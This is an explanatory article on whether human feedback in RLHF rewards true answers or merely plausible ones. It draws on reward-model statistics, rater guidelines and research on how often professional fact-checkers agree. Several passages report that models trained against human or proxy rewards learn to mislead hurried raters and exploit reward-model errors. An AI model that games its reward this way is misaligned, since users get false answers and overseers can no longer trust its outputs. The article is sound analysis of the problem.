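# Can human feedback reward truth rather than plausibility? What fact-checking research shows

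## Preference training, truth labels and agreement statistics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' output. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to steer a model towards answers that people prefer. The method suits qualities that are hard to write down as rules, such as tact or clarity. It is harder to use for truth, because a rater who has not checked a statement can record only its plausibility, meaning how true it seems, and a model trained on such ratings may learn to write plausible answers instead of true ones. Professional fact-checkers also have to decide whether statements are true, and research on how they work and how far they agree helps to show how useful a rater's verdict on truth is as training data.

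RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model's answer is right. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but usually not whether a claim about history or medicine is true, so developers still depend on people or other AI models to judge such claims. According to Lambert, nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI judgments in the latest systems.

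### From comparisons to a reward

The basic procedure has three steps. Developers start with a model that has learned to continue text, and fine-tune it on example answers until it responds to instructions. They then collect preference labels, in which a rater compares two or more answers to a question and records which is better, and they train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels. Finally, the language model answers new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores.

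*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model of this type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model learned from rankings on some 33,000 prompts. The final step used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so only the reward model scored the answers at that stage.

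A comparison is not yet a score. To get from one to the other, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It assigns each answer a positive strength p and sets the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at pA/(pA + pB). If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points 0.95. During fitting, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 0.73, and 1.31 if it was 0.27. Over many thousands of pairs, fitting adjusts the scores to reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible.

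The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged, and no particular score separates true answers from false ones. When both answers are false, the preferred one still gets the higher score. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is often not correct, only better than the alternative.

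Suppose a user asks for the longest river wholly inside France. Answer A is the Seine, with the details that it rises in Burgundy and flows about 775 kilometres through Paris to the Channel. Answer B is "probably the Loire". B is correct, because the Loire is more than 200 kilometres longer. But A's details about the Seine are accurate, so a rater who checks only those will find nothing wrong. If 73 raters in 100 prefer A, a well-fitted reward model will score A about one point higher than B, and the last step of training will make the language model more likely to write answers like A.

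Developers limit how far they optimise the language model for the score. For InstructGPT, OpenAI subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's output drifted from that of the fine-tuned model it started from, because a model optimised too hard against a reward model begins to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The penalty slows the drift whether it is towards truth or towards plausibility.

### Correctness, approval and predicted approval

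The river example involves three separate quantities: whether the answer is correct, whether a person approves it, and what score the reward model predicts. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured all three on each of two tasks, answering questions about a long passage and writing a program. The table shows the measure used for each quantity. A unit test, in the right-hand column, is a small automated check that a program gives the right output for a given input.

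| Quantity | Reading questions | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Answer key from three to five people with no time limit | Program passes all unit tests, 34 on average |
| Human approval | One rater's verdict within 3 minutes | One rater's verdict within 10 minutes |
| Training reward | Score from a model fitted to human judgments | Program passes the two simplest unit tests |

The developer wants correct answers, but paying experts to take as long as they need to judge every answer in a training run costs too much. Human approval costs less, but people in a hurry miss subtle errors and tend to approve assertive answers. The training reward costs even less and inherits those weaknesses.

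For the programming task, Wen and colleagues also report correlations, where 1 means perfect correspondence and 0 means none. Two raters' verdicts on a program correlated at 0.63. A rater's verdict correlated at 0.59 with the training reward, but at only 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. The correlation with the reward is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the reward to imitate raters, after a pilot study in which raters typically wrote two or three simple tests. The raters were computer science and engineering students with programming experience, and they could run the code, yet their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another than with correctness. Training against such a reward made the raters' errors more frequent.

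A preference label records which answer is better, or how good one answer is, while a truth label records whether a claim or answer is true. When raters give truth labels and a reference standard exists (a stronger judgment, such as an answer key), researchers can compute the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as correct. They can rarely do this with preference labels. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the datasets open to analysis typically hold the prompt, the candidate answers and a mark for the winner. Such records don't show whether a rater chose after ten minutes of searching or guessed.

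### What raters are told about truth

The published extracts from OpenAI's instructions to InstructGPT's labelers define a truthful output as one that "contains accurate information, and doesn't mislead the user". When labeling the data used to train the reward model, labelers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* explains that in the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Even then, they could prefer a much more helpful answer to a slightly more truthful one, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law.

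Most other early work did not treat truth as a separate criterion. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, treats accuracy as part of helpfulness and leaves out honesty because none of the work it covers addressed honesty directly.

Newer instructions are more detailed. The fullest public example is from the chip company NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer datasets are, by Lambert's account, the largest recent collections of human preferences released for language models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Each annotator scored both answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including correctness, which required an answer "based on facts, no hallucinations, no mistakes". The annotator then ranked the pair, putting overall helpfulness first and correctness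 second. These rules give truth real weight, since an entirely correct answer should rank as "much better" than one with a major mistake.

Truthfulness is still one consideration among several, as an example in the guidelines shows. A user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament, and one answer names Spain with the wrong date and city, while the other names England with the right date and city. Annotators should prefer the first, despite its extra error, because the user wanted to know the winner. Most readers would agree, but the label that reaches the reward model marks the whole answer as better, with no indication that two of its three facts are false.

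Wang and colleagues encouraged HelpSteer3 annotators to search the web and check claims, but did not require it. They banned AI tools, and their guidelines set no time limit. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), another preference dataset, annotators could consult both search engines and leading AI models, under strict rules for each type of task. Each HelpSteer3 annotator wrote a sentence or two of justification, which gives some evidence of what they had in mind. About 49% of these justifications contained a word connected with correctness, and 62% did in science and mathematics. However, the word list was broad, including "complete" and "missing" as well as "accurate", and a rater can call an answer accurate without having checked it.

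Time limits vary a good deal. The 16 annotators in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), all with at least a master's degree, compared pairs of long research reports. Their guidelines recommended 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the organisers flagged any pair that took less than three. The four criteria were alignment with the request, usefulness, completeness and coherence. Factual accuracy was not a named criterion, although annotators did check whether citations supported the claims beside them. This check is useful, but a claim that matches its citation can still be false if the cited source is wrong. Raters of legal answers in *JudgmentBench* (2026) had about 20 minutes per evaluation. Some evaluations included documents of over 100 pages, which raters were free to skim. They had to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss",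 as ties were not allowed.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) reports how long truth labels take to produce. A Japanese annotation company had three people label each of 1,952 atomic claims, which are single checkable assertions taken from longer answers. For each claim, an annotator read up to ten web pages, then recorded a verdict, the address of the evidence and the passage that decided the verdict. The work took 294 hours, or about three minutes per annotation. At that rate, one person would need half an hour to check an answer with ten claims, and an hour to check a preference comparison between two such answers. These times exclude searching, because the annotators were given the candidate pages.

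Raters who have 10 or 20 minutes for two long answers probably don't check most of what they read. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators short of time are likely to fall back on surface features, and they may interpret a word such as "honest" differently even when they share the same values.

### How journalists check a claim

Professional fact-checkers start with a single claim and look for evidence about it. *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks* (Nieminen and Sankari, 2021) summarises their usual steps, drawing on the media scholar Lucas Graves's fieldwork among three American organisations. The fact-checkers first choose a claim, weighing its news value and political importance. They often ask the speaker for an explanation, which supporters defend as fair and thorough, while opponents fear that it lets in subjectivity and political influence. They trace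 the claim to its original source and follow how it spread. They look for data from nonpartisan bodies, preferably government agencies, and ask experts to interpret it. Finally, they publish the verdict with their sources and reasoning so that readers can repeat the check, whereas a preference label normally comes without sources or reasoning.

### Agreement, reliability and validity

Researchers usually judge the quality of either kind of label by first checking whether raters agree. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. The same measure can compare a rater's choices with their own earlier ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases.

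Percentage agreement flatters raters when one label is much more common than the other. Imagine two raters who each mark 90 of 100 answers "true", with no relation between their choices. By luck alone they would both say "true" on 81 answers and both say "false" on one, which makes 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

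Here observed and expected agreement are both 0.82, so kappa is 0. If each rater had marked half the answers "true", expected agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 82% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means that raters agree less than chance would predict. InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.45, ignoring ties and assuming that each answer in a pair was equally likely to win. When nearly all the items are true, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero even if the raters are careful, so kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of labels.

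Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Weighted kappa treats a wide disagreement as worse than a narrow one, which suits graded scales. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted much like kappa, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the agreement expected by chance. Researchers like it for large labelling projects because it accepts any number of raters, handles items that some raters skipped, and can treat "true" against "false" as a larger disagreement than "true" against "mostly true".

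An agreement statistic also depends on whether it was computed before or after filtering. Wang and colleagues report a very high weighted kappa of 0.89, but they first kept only the three annotations on each item that agreed best, then dropped items on which even those three differed widely. They attribute the result partly to this filtering, along with strict recruitment and quality control. The 0.89 therefore describes agreement among the remaining labels, not how often two annotators would agree on a new comparison.

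All of these statistics measure reliability, the degree to which repeated or independent ratings of the same item match. They do not measure validity, the degree to which a rating measures what it is meant to measure, which here is truth. Low reliability limits validity. If two raters give opposite true-or-false verdicts on 30 of 100 claims, one of them must be wrong each time, so they make at least 30 errors in 200 verdicts and their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. But high reliability does not guarantee validity, because raters can agree on a wrong answer, as a hundred raters who all chose the Seine would.

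Averaging many labels tends to cancel out errors that differ from rater to rater, but not systematic errors, which push every rater the same way in response to some feature of the answer, such as a confident tone. High agreement among raters can therefore result from a shared error.

Validity therefore needs an outside reference standard, which "gold" labels do not always provide. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, annotators had to match at least 80% of gold labels before they could start, but the researchers had made those labels by discussing which report was better, so the test measured whether annotators shared the researchers' preferences. The answer key for the reading questions in Wen and colleagues' experiment is a stronger standard because the people who made it had the whole passage and no time limit, though it also consists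 of human judgments. For claims about public affairs, the usual standard is a professional fact-checker's verdict, which is more trustworthy if a second fact-checker, working independently, would reach the same one.

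## How often professional fact-checkers agree

Fact-checking organisations rarely set out to check one another's verdicts, so to measure how far they agree, researchers have to search published fact-checks for claims that two organisations happened to check. There are few of these. *Lost in translation* (2023), an analysis of fact-checks from around the world, reports that 11.7% of them repeat an earlier check. The share ranges from about 7% to 32%, depending on how similar two claims must be to count as the same. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025), in *FACTors*, collected 118,112 fact-checks in English from 39 organisations and found that about 6% concerned a claim that another of the 39 had also checked. Claims that attract several fact-checkers tend to be popular, so studies of agreement describe prominent claims better than obscure ones.

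### Agreement during American election campaigns

The communication scholar Michelle Amazeen found some of the highest rates of agreement when she compared how FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker column checked political advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 presidential campaigns. According to the American Press Institute's *Fact-checker agreement during U.S. presidential campaigns*, at least two of the three outlets had checked 53 claims from 2008 and 97 from 2012. The outlets agreed on 95% to 100% of these claims, depending on which were compared. For 2012, that works out to about two disagreements among the 97 claims.

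These figures show that the outlets nearly always agreed on whether a claim was inaccurate at all, which is fairly easy to agree on. They don't show whether the outlets agreed on how inaccurate it was. PolitiFact rates statements on six levels, from True down to Pants on Fire, while the Fact Checker awards one to four Pinocchios, with more for worse statements. Amazeen treated all gradations of inaccuracy as the same, so a mild criticism from one outlet and a severe one from another counted as agreement (Poynter, 2017). She told Poynter, a journalism institute, that she did this because her earlier work had found little correspondence between the two scales.

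*Fact-Checking Polarized Politics* (Marietta, Barker and Bowser, 2015) examined how the same three outlets had treated three disputed subjects, rather than a set of advertisements. According to the summary in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023), the outlets agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt. Only PolitiFact had assessed the influence of racism, so readers could not compare its assessment with the other outlets'. The difference between climate change and the debt makes sense, because scientists can measure whether the climate is changing, whereas the consequences of a debt depend on forecasts and on what one counts as harm.

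Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, asked whether two outlets gave the same statement the same rating. She gathered 1,178 fact-checks from PolitiFact and 325 from the Fact Checker, all on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential race. Two people compared the titles to decide which fact-checks concerned the same statement. They found 77 matches, and the outlets agreed on 49 of them, or 64%. Lim reports that the outlets performed fairly well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths, but agreed much less often on statements in the range of "Half True" or "Mostly False".

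An earlier, 2017 draft of Lim's paper had different figures and attracted mocking headlines about fact-checkers who could not agree on the truth. It covered 71 matching statements. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), gave a kappa of 0.52, which Lim considered much too low by social science standards. Lim also wrote in the draft that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings".

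Poynter showed that this last claim was wrong. Lim had converted both scales to five points, and no statement received the best rating from one outlet and either of the two worst from the other. The "opposite" ratings appeared only when she split each scale in two, which put "Half True" on the true side and "Three Pinocchios" on the false side, although the two ratings are adjacent. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, added that the scales do not line up exactly, because one Pinocchio could correspond to either "Mostly True" or "Half True".

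The measured rate of agreement depends heavily on where the rating scale is cut. Amazeen put the cut between accurate statements and everything else, so "Half True" and "Three Pinocchios" would count as agreement. In a draft, Lim put it in the middle of the scale, where most of the disagreement lay, so the same pair counted as a contradiction.

### Snopes and PolitiFact on 749 claims

Lee and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison. They collected all 11,639 fact-checks that Snopes, a website that began by investigating internet rumours, published between January 2016 and August 2022, and all 10,710 that PolitiFact published in the same period. A computer program compared the words in the outlets' summaries of the claims, giving more weight to rare words, and counted two claims as the same if their similarity passed a threshold. It matched 749 of the Snopes claims to a PolitiFact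 claim.

Snopes and PolitiFact gave identical ratings to 521 of these claims, or 69.6%. Lee and colleagues had already merged "False" with "Pants on Fire". When they also merged "False" with "Mostly False" and "True" with "Mostly True", agreement rose only to 74.2%. They then read all 228 pairs of differing ratings and sorted them by why they differed.

| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
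|---|---|
| Snopes has extra categories, such as "Scam" or "Satire" | 98 |
| The outlets focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar, but the key fact was different | 57 |
| One outlet checked earlier and found the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

A rumour about a congressional pay raise illustrates the second reason. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether members of Congress had given themselves a 21% raise, and both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim "False". PolitiFact agreed on every fact but rated it "Mostly False", giving it some credit because the budget increase behind the rumour was real: a 2022 spending bill had raised the budgets for lawmakers' offices.

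In the third group, the program had matched different claims. For example, Snopes rated a claim that five people died during the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021 as true, and PolitiFact rated a claim that only one did as false, so the two verdicts agree. The fourth group includes a rumour that the rapper DMX had taken a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack. Snopes called it unproven, and three days later PolitiFact called it false.

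The only contradiction concerned the politician Ben Carson, who had written in a column that anyone involved in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. The outlets were checking a claim that Carson had said this about illegal immigrants. Even here, they read the same text and differed over what "anyone" meant. Snopes took it to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could cover any American and rated the claim "Mostly False".

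Lee and colleagues conclude that the two outlets agree to a high degree, with one conflict in 749 claims. This conclusion is fair if a conflict means that one outlet calls a claim true while the other calls it false, but it overstates their general agreement for two reasons.

One reason is that the researchers checked by hand only the pairs with different ratings. When they had tested the program on Lim's data, about a quarter of its matches were false. At that rate, roughly 187 of the 749 pairs would be false matches. The researchers found 57 of these among the disagreements, which leaves about 130 among the 521 apparent agreements. That is plausible, since most checked claims are false, so two unrelated claims will often get the same rating. Removing only the 57 raises exact agreement from 70% to 75%, but also removing the other 130 brings it back to 70%. This estimate is rough because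 the program may have done better or worse on Snopes claims than on Lim's.

The other reason is that explaining a disagreement does not always remove it. It seems right to set aside the mismatched claims and the cases where Snopes used labels that PolitiFact lacks. But in the 59 cases with a different focus, two competent fact-checkers looked at one claim and published different verdicts, and a reader or a reward model would get only the verdicts. If those cases and the 13 differences of timing count as disagreements, agreement is about 89%. The researchers also knew both ratings when they looked for reasons, and someone looking for a harmless explanation can usually find one. In a stricter test, they would have mixed agreements with disagreements, hidden the ratings, and asked readers whether each pair of articles reached the same conclusion.

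### Agreement on falsity and on severity

Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, separated whether a statement is false from how bad it is. They used statements from Donald Trump's first term as president, for which the Washington Post had built a database of 30,573 false or misleading statements and PolitiFact had rated 513 statements "Half True" or worse. Two of the researchers searched the Post's database for each of the 513. They counted two statements as a match if they shared a short phrase, concerned the same topic, and were made within three days of each other. The two searchers agreed 92.8% of the time, with an alpha of 0.80, so even deciding whether two statements are the same involves some judgment.

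The Post's database contained 77.4% of the 513 statements. For 109 statements rated by both the Post and PolitiFact, the correlation between the severity ratings was 0.451. The outlets agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "Pants on Fire", but the Post's ratings looked almost random for statements that PolitiFact rated half true. Most differences were a single step on the scale. The outlets differed more on Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, while PolitiFact rated it half true because Trump had once received an award for donating land in New York State.

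The researchers found almost no conflict over whether statements were true or false. PolitiFact had rated another 64 of Trump's statements "True" or "Mostly True", and only one of these appeared in the Post's database. The researchers also drew 100 PolitiFact checks at random and looked for other checks of the same statements. Snopes had checked 8 of them and FactCheck.org 21, and neither disagreed with PolitiFact about whether a statement was true.

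The correlation of 0.451 is compatible with near-total agreement on truth because it covers only statements that both outlets had already judged false or misleading. It measures how similarly the outlets ranked the severity of those statements. Suppose that such statements have an average severity of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and that the two outlets' ratings of them correlate at 0.45. Adding an equal number of accurate statements, which both outlets rate 0, raises the correlation for the whole set to 0.87, even though the ratings of the original statements stay the same.

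The near-absence of conflict is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Post's database left out statements that the Post judged true. If PolitiFact called a statement false and the Post checked it and found it accurate, the researchers would count it as one that the Post had not selected. They could detect a conflict only when PolitiFact approved a statement that the Post had condemned. Markowitz and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not allow a complete comparison. The check against Snopes and FactCheck.org does not have this flaw, but it includes only a few dozen verdicts.

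As another test of the verdicts, the four researchers each checked ten statements that both outlets had covered, without consulting any published fact-check. All four agreed on eight. On the other two, three agreed and the fourth leaned the same way but found the evidence too ambiguous for a firm verdict. This is useful support, although ten statements is a small sample.

### Brazil, Spain and specialist experts

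These comparisons all involve a handful of American outlets, and none covers the years since 2022. The field has changed since then. Ryan (2026) reports that the Duke Reporters' Lab's annual count found 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide, and that Glenn Kessler, the Post's longtime fact-checker, took a buyout in July 2025.

Election debates test agreement better than ordinary news does, because several organisations check the same event at the same time. Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, compared how five Brazilian organisations checked the 2022 presidential debates. According to Altuncu and colleagues, Lelo analysed 600 fact-checks, of which 142 overlapped, and the organisations agreed on 97 of those (68%). Lelo describes a "widespread lack of consistency" and attributes it to conflicting methods and different interpretations of the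 candidates' words.

Spanish fact-checkers agreed much more often. In *Fact-checking de los debates electorales*, Hidalgo-Cobo, Ventura-Salom and López-Marcos (2024) studied fact-checks of a televised debate in July 2023 between Pedro Sánchez and Alberto Núñez Feijóo, the two main candidates for prime minister. Four organisations published 66 verdicts on 27 statements, and 16 of the statements received verdicts from at least three of the four. The verdicts clearly conflicted on only one of those 16, a statement by Feijóo about self-employed workers that two organisations called true and a third, Newtral, called misleading. The other differences were slight, such as "false, but..." from one outlet and a yellow light from another.

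However, the four Spanish organisations all belong to Comprobado, an alliance against election disinformation whose members share fact-checks. Hidalgo-Cobo and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the verdicts were so alike. Newtral, the one organisation that dissented, was the only one whose article on the debate did not mention the alliance. If the other three pooled their research, their matching verdicts may be little better evidence of agreement than a single verdict.

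The table puts the main results side by side.

| Source | Claims compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American Press Institute, 2012 campaign | 97 | 95–100% agreed on whether the claim was inaccurate |
| Lim | 77 | 64% had the same verdict |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 | 70% had the same rating, before adjustment |
| Lelo | 142 | 68% had the same verdict |
| Hidalgo-Cobo and colleagues | 16 | 15 had no clear conflict |

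The three studies in the middle differ in country, outlets and matching method, but all found between 64% and 70% agreement. The two higher figures come from a study that ignored degrees of inaccuracy and one whose fact-checkers worked in an alliance.

More recent studies in which specialists judged claims under controlled conditions do not show better agreement. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts each assessed the same five health claims using the same research abstracts. Agreement remained low even after several revisions to the task. Five claims are too few for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that experts can disagree even when they use the same evidence. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, expert evaluators reached an alpha of only 0.39 when they verified claims.

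### Base rates and kappa

Percentages like these are hard to compare because they depend on the base rate, the share of claims that receive each verdict. Kappa corrects for this, but it changes with the base rate even when the percentage of agreement stays the same.

Take two fact-checkers who agree on 90 of 100 claims. In the first case each calls half the claims true and half false, so expected agreement is 0.50:

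kappa = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

In the second case each calls 90% of the claims false, which raises expected agreement to 0.82:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

*Decide less, communicate more* cites a common convention in which values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement. Under this convention, the same 90% counts as substantial agreement in one case and moderate agreement in the other.

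Some readers treat the lower figure as a quirk of the formula, but the counts behind it show a real weakness.

| | Verdicts split evenly | 90% of verdicts "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "false" | 45 | 85 |
| Both say "true" | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second case, each fact-checker rated ten claims true, and the other agreed on only five of them, or half, compared with nine in ten in the first case. The 90% agreement rate doesn't show this difference because most of the agreement in the second case is on claims that both rated false. The lower kappa is therefore the better guide to whether a "true" label can be trusted.

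The second case is also closer to the published record. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyses 214,646 fact-checked claims from an international database, with verdicts grouped as 76.3% false, 19.4% unclear and 4.3% true. Two people assigning verdicts at random in those proportions would agree on 62% of claims. Agreement of 70% would then give a kappa of only 0.21, and 90% a kappa of 0.74. These values do not apply directly to the American and Brazilian studies, because the outlets in them had their own mixes of verdicts and finer scales lower the agreement expected by chance. Still, 70% agreement may be only slightly better than chance if nearly all the claims under review are false.

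The 0.52 in Lim's draft may also partly reflect the many disagreements between neighbouring ratings, which weighted kappa would have penalised less. A single agreement figure is therefore hard to interpret without the full table comparing the two outlets' ratings.

### Whether agreement shows accuracy

Even if fact-checkers agreed perfectly, their verdicts could still be wrong. Political scientists and communication scholars debated this problem in the journal *Critical Review*. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected to common practices such as giving one verdict to a statement that contains several facts, and calling predictions accurate or inaccurate before the events happen. They also argued that fact-checkers have no systematic way to choose claims, and that a verdict depends on which context one considers relevant, which is usually open to dispute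 in politics.

Some of these practices are common. In a random sample of 858 PolitiFact checks, Nieminen and Sankari found that 33% gave a single rating to a statement with more than one claim, and 11% rated something the researchers considered uncheckable, such as a vague claim or a claim about the future. They still thought that PolitiFact did well overall, and that a verdict can be legitimate despite some subjectivity if the fact-checker justifies it with evidence and names the sources.

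In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had overgeneralised. She argued that they drew examples from organisations that did not check facts regularly or consistently, and gave no numbers to support some of their criticisms. In fact-checkers' defence, she cited her own finding that they were highly consistent with one another. The reasoning is that if fact-checking were as subjective as its critics believe, separate organisations would often reach different verdicts.

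Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that agreement among fact-checkers does not prove they are accurate. They might agree because they all have access to the truth, but they might equally agree because they share political biases. He also complained that Amazeen had overlooked the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

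Uscinski is right on the logical point. If fact-checkers tend to make the same errors, they will agree more often, but their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two fact-checkers each give the correct true-or-false verdict 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will both be right on 81% of claims and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree on 82% of claims and be right in almost 99% of those cases. If they always make the same errors, they will agree on every claim but be right on only 90%.

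Published fact-checks lie somewhere between these extremes. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited the earlier one from Snopes, and the Spanish organisations belonged to an alliance. Fact-checkers also tend to rely on the same government statistics and kinds of experts. If those sources are wrong, fact-checkers will make the same errors, but they would also share sources if they all consulted the best evidence available.

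Uscinski's alternative explanation, shared political bias, does not fit the evidence especially well. Bias has the most room to operate on ambiguous statements, so fact-checkers with the same bias should agree on many of these. But Lim, like Markowitz and colleagues, found the weakest agreement on half-truths and the strongest on flagrant falsehoods. This does not rule out a common bias, since all the outlets could be too harsh on one party and still differ over how harsh to be. A better test would be whether outlets with opposite political leanings agree as often as outlets with the same leaning. Altuncu and colleagues provide much of the data for this test, including 2,977 claims that more than one organisation checked and a computer model's estimate of each organisation's leaning, but they do not report how often the verdicts matched.

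Amazeen's argument also has some force, because Snopes and PolitiFact would probably contradict each other more than once in several hundred claims if verdicts were mostly a matter of taste. Agreement is good evidence that fact-checking isn't arbitrary, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, because comparing verdicts cannot reveal errors that all the fact-checkers make.

### Rater agreement as a quality check

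Research on fact-checkers suggests that low agreement in truth labels is worth investigating but does not always mean the raters were careless. Professional fact-checkers had far more time than most raters and published their reasons, yet they gave the same rating only about two-thirds of the time. Much of the difference came from how they read the claim or where they drew the line between neighbouring ratings. More careful raters would not fix either problem, but more precisely worded claims would help with the first and clearer definitions of each rating with the second. To find out which applies, a developer has to read a sample of the disagreements, and also a sample of the agreements to avoid the one-sided check in the Snopes comparison.

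High agreement is reassuring only if the raters worked separately and based their verdicts on more than plausibility. Otherwise they may share the same errors, as raters seem to have done in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. They could well agree more often than professional fact-checkers do. A developer can look for shared errors by including claims with known answers, some of them false but plausible, and counting how many of the false ones the raters accept.

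Agreement can also mislead developers who use it to decide which labels to keep, as Wang and colleagues did with preference comparisons. If raters of AI answers disagree on the same kinds of claims as fact-checkers, a similar filter on truth labels would mostly remove half-truths and leave obvious truths and falsehoods. The remaining labels would have a higher kappa, but a reward model trained on them would learn less about how to score half-truths.

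## How the choice of claims affects truth labels

Claim selection, the choice of which statements to check, happens before anyone filters labels by agreement and so changes which claims stay in a dataset. Fact-checkers choose claims that seem worth checking, so even if every verdict is correct, the verdicts misrepresent how often people or AI systems say false things.

### How fact-checkers pick claims

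Before checking a statement, journalists at PolitiFact ask whether it rests on a verifiable fact, whether it may leave a misleading impression, whether it is significant, whether others are likely to repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. Writers at Check Your Fact, another American site, similarly look for claims that are "extremely misleading or surprising" and avoid opinions and ambiguous wording, according to the site's *Our Methodology*. Nieminen and Sankari found that some uncheckable claims still get through at PolitiFact.

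*The truth game* (Cazzamatta, 2025) drew on 40 interviews with fact-checkers and 3,154 articles from more than 20 organisations in eight countries. Fact-checkers first required that a claim be checkable in principle, that enough evidence be available, and that the claim had spread so widely that a fact-check would not simply give it more publicity. They then weighed matters such as timeliness and the speaker's prominence. The choice of claims also varied by type of organisation. *Fact-Checkers as New Journalistic Mediators* (Cazzamatta, 2025) reports that 90% to 100% of fact-checks at the global news agencies, except the German agency dpa, dealt with online rumours rather than politicians' statements.

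These criteria make sense for a small newsroom, because few readers need confirmation of something nobody doubts. But the resulting record contains few ordinary true statements and few false statements that sound too reasonable to question. The shortage of plausible falsehoods is a problem for AI training, because those are the falsehoods raters are most likely to accept.

### Posts that people doubt

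*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) examines the claims that ordinary users want checked. On the social network X, users can tag Grok, the platform's AI assistant, under a post and ask whether it is true. Grok usually answers publicly within about a minute. The researchers used four search phrases, such as "is this true", to collect a 10% random sample of these requests from January and February 2026. The sample contained 47,899 requests about 39,186 posts, of which 29,294 remained after the researchers removed deleted posts and posts that were themselves replies.

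Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Including mixed answers and refusals, it judged 40.0% of the posts true and 37.9% false. Among posts with a true or false verdict, the share judged true varied little by subject, from 49.4% for religion and identity to 58.3% for science and the environment. American adults seem to expect roughly this share. When the researchers asked 1,000 of them how often Grok calls a queried claim true, the median answer was between 45% and 54%.

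Professional fact-checkers publish few true verdicts. In the collection that Altuncu and colleagues assembled, Wack and Warren calculate that 8% of claims were rated true, or 11% with "Mostly True" included. Among the 26 organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The one outlier was Wisconsin Watch, where 73.7% of the verdicts were true. It answers readers' questions with a yes or no, which suggests that the low share elsewhere comes more from how organisations select claims than from how they check them.

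### The Community Notes display rule

X also has a system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write notes on posts and other volunteers rate how helpful the notes are. X describes its purpose as adding context to "potentially misleading posts". A volunteer can instead mark a post as "not misleading" and explain why, but X never shows such a note under the post, however well others rate it. Wack and Warren found this rule in the system's public code, which excludes these notes from both of the ways a note can qualify for display.

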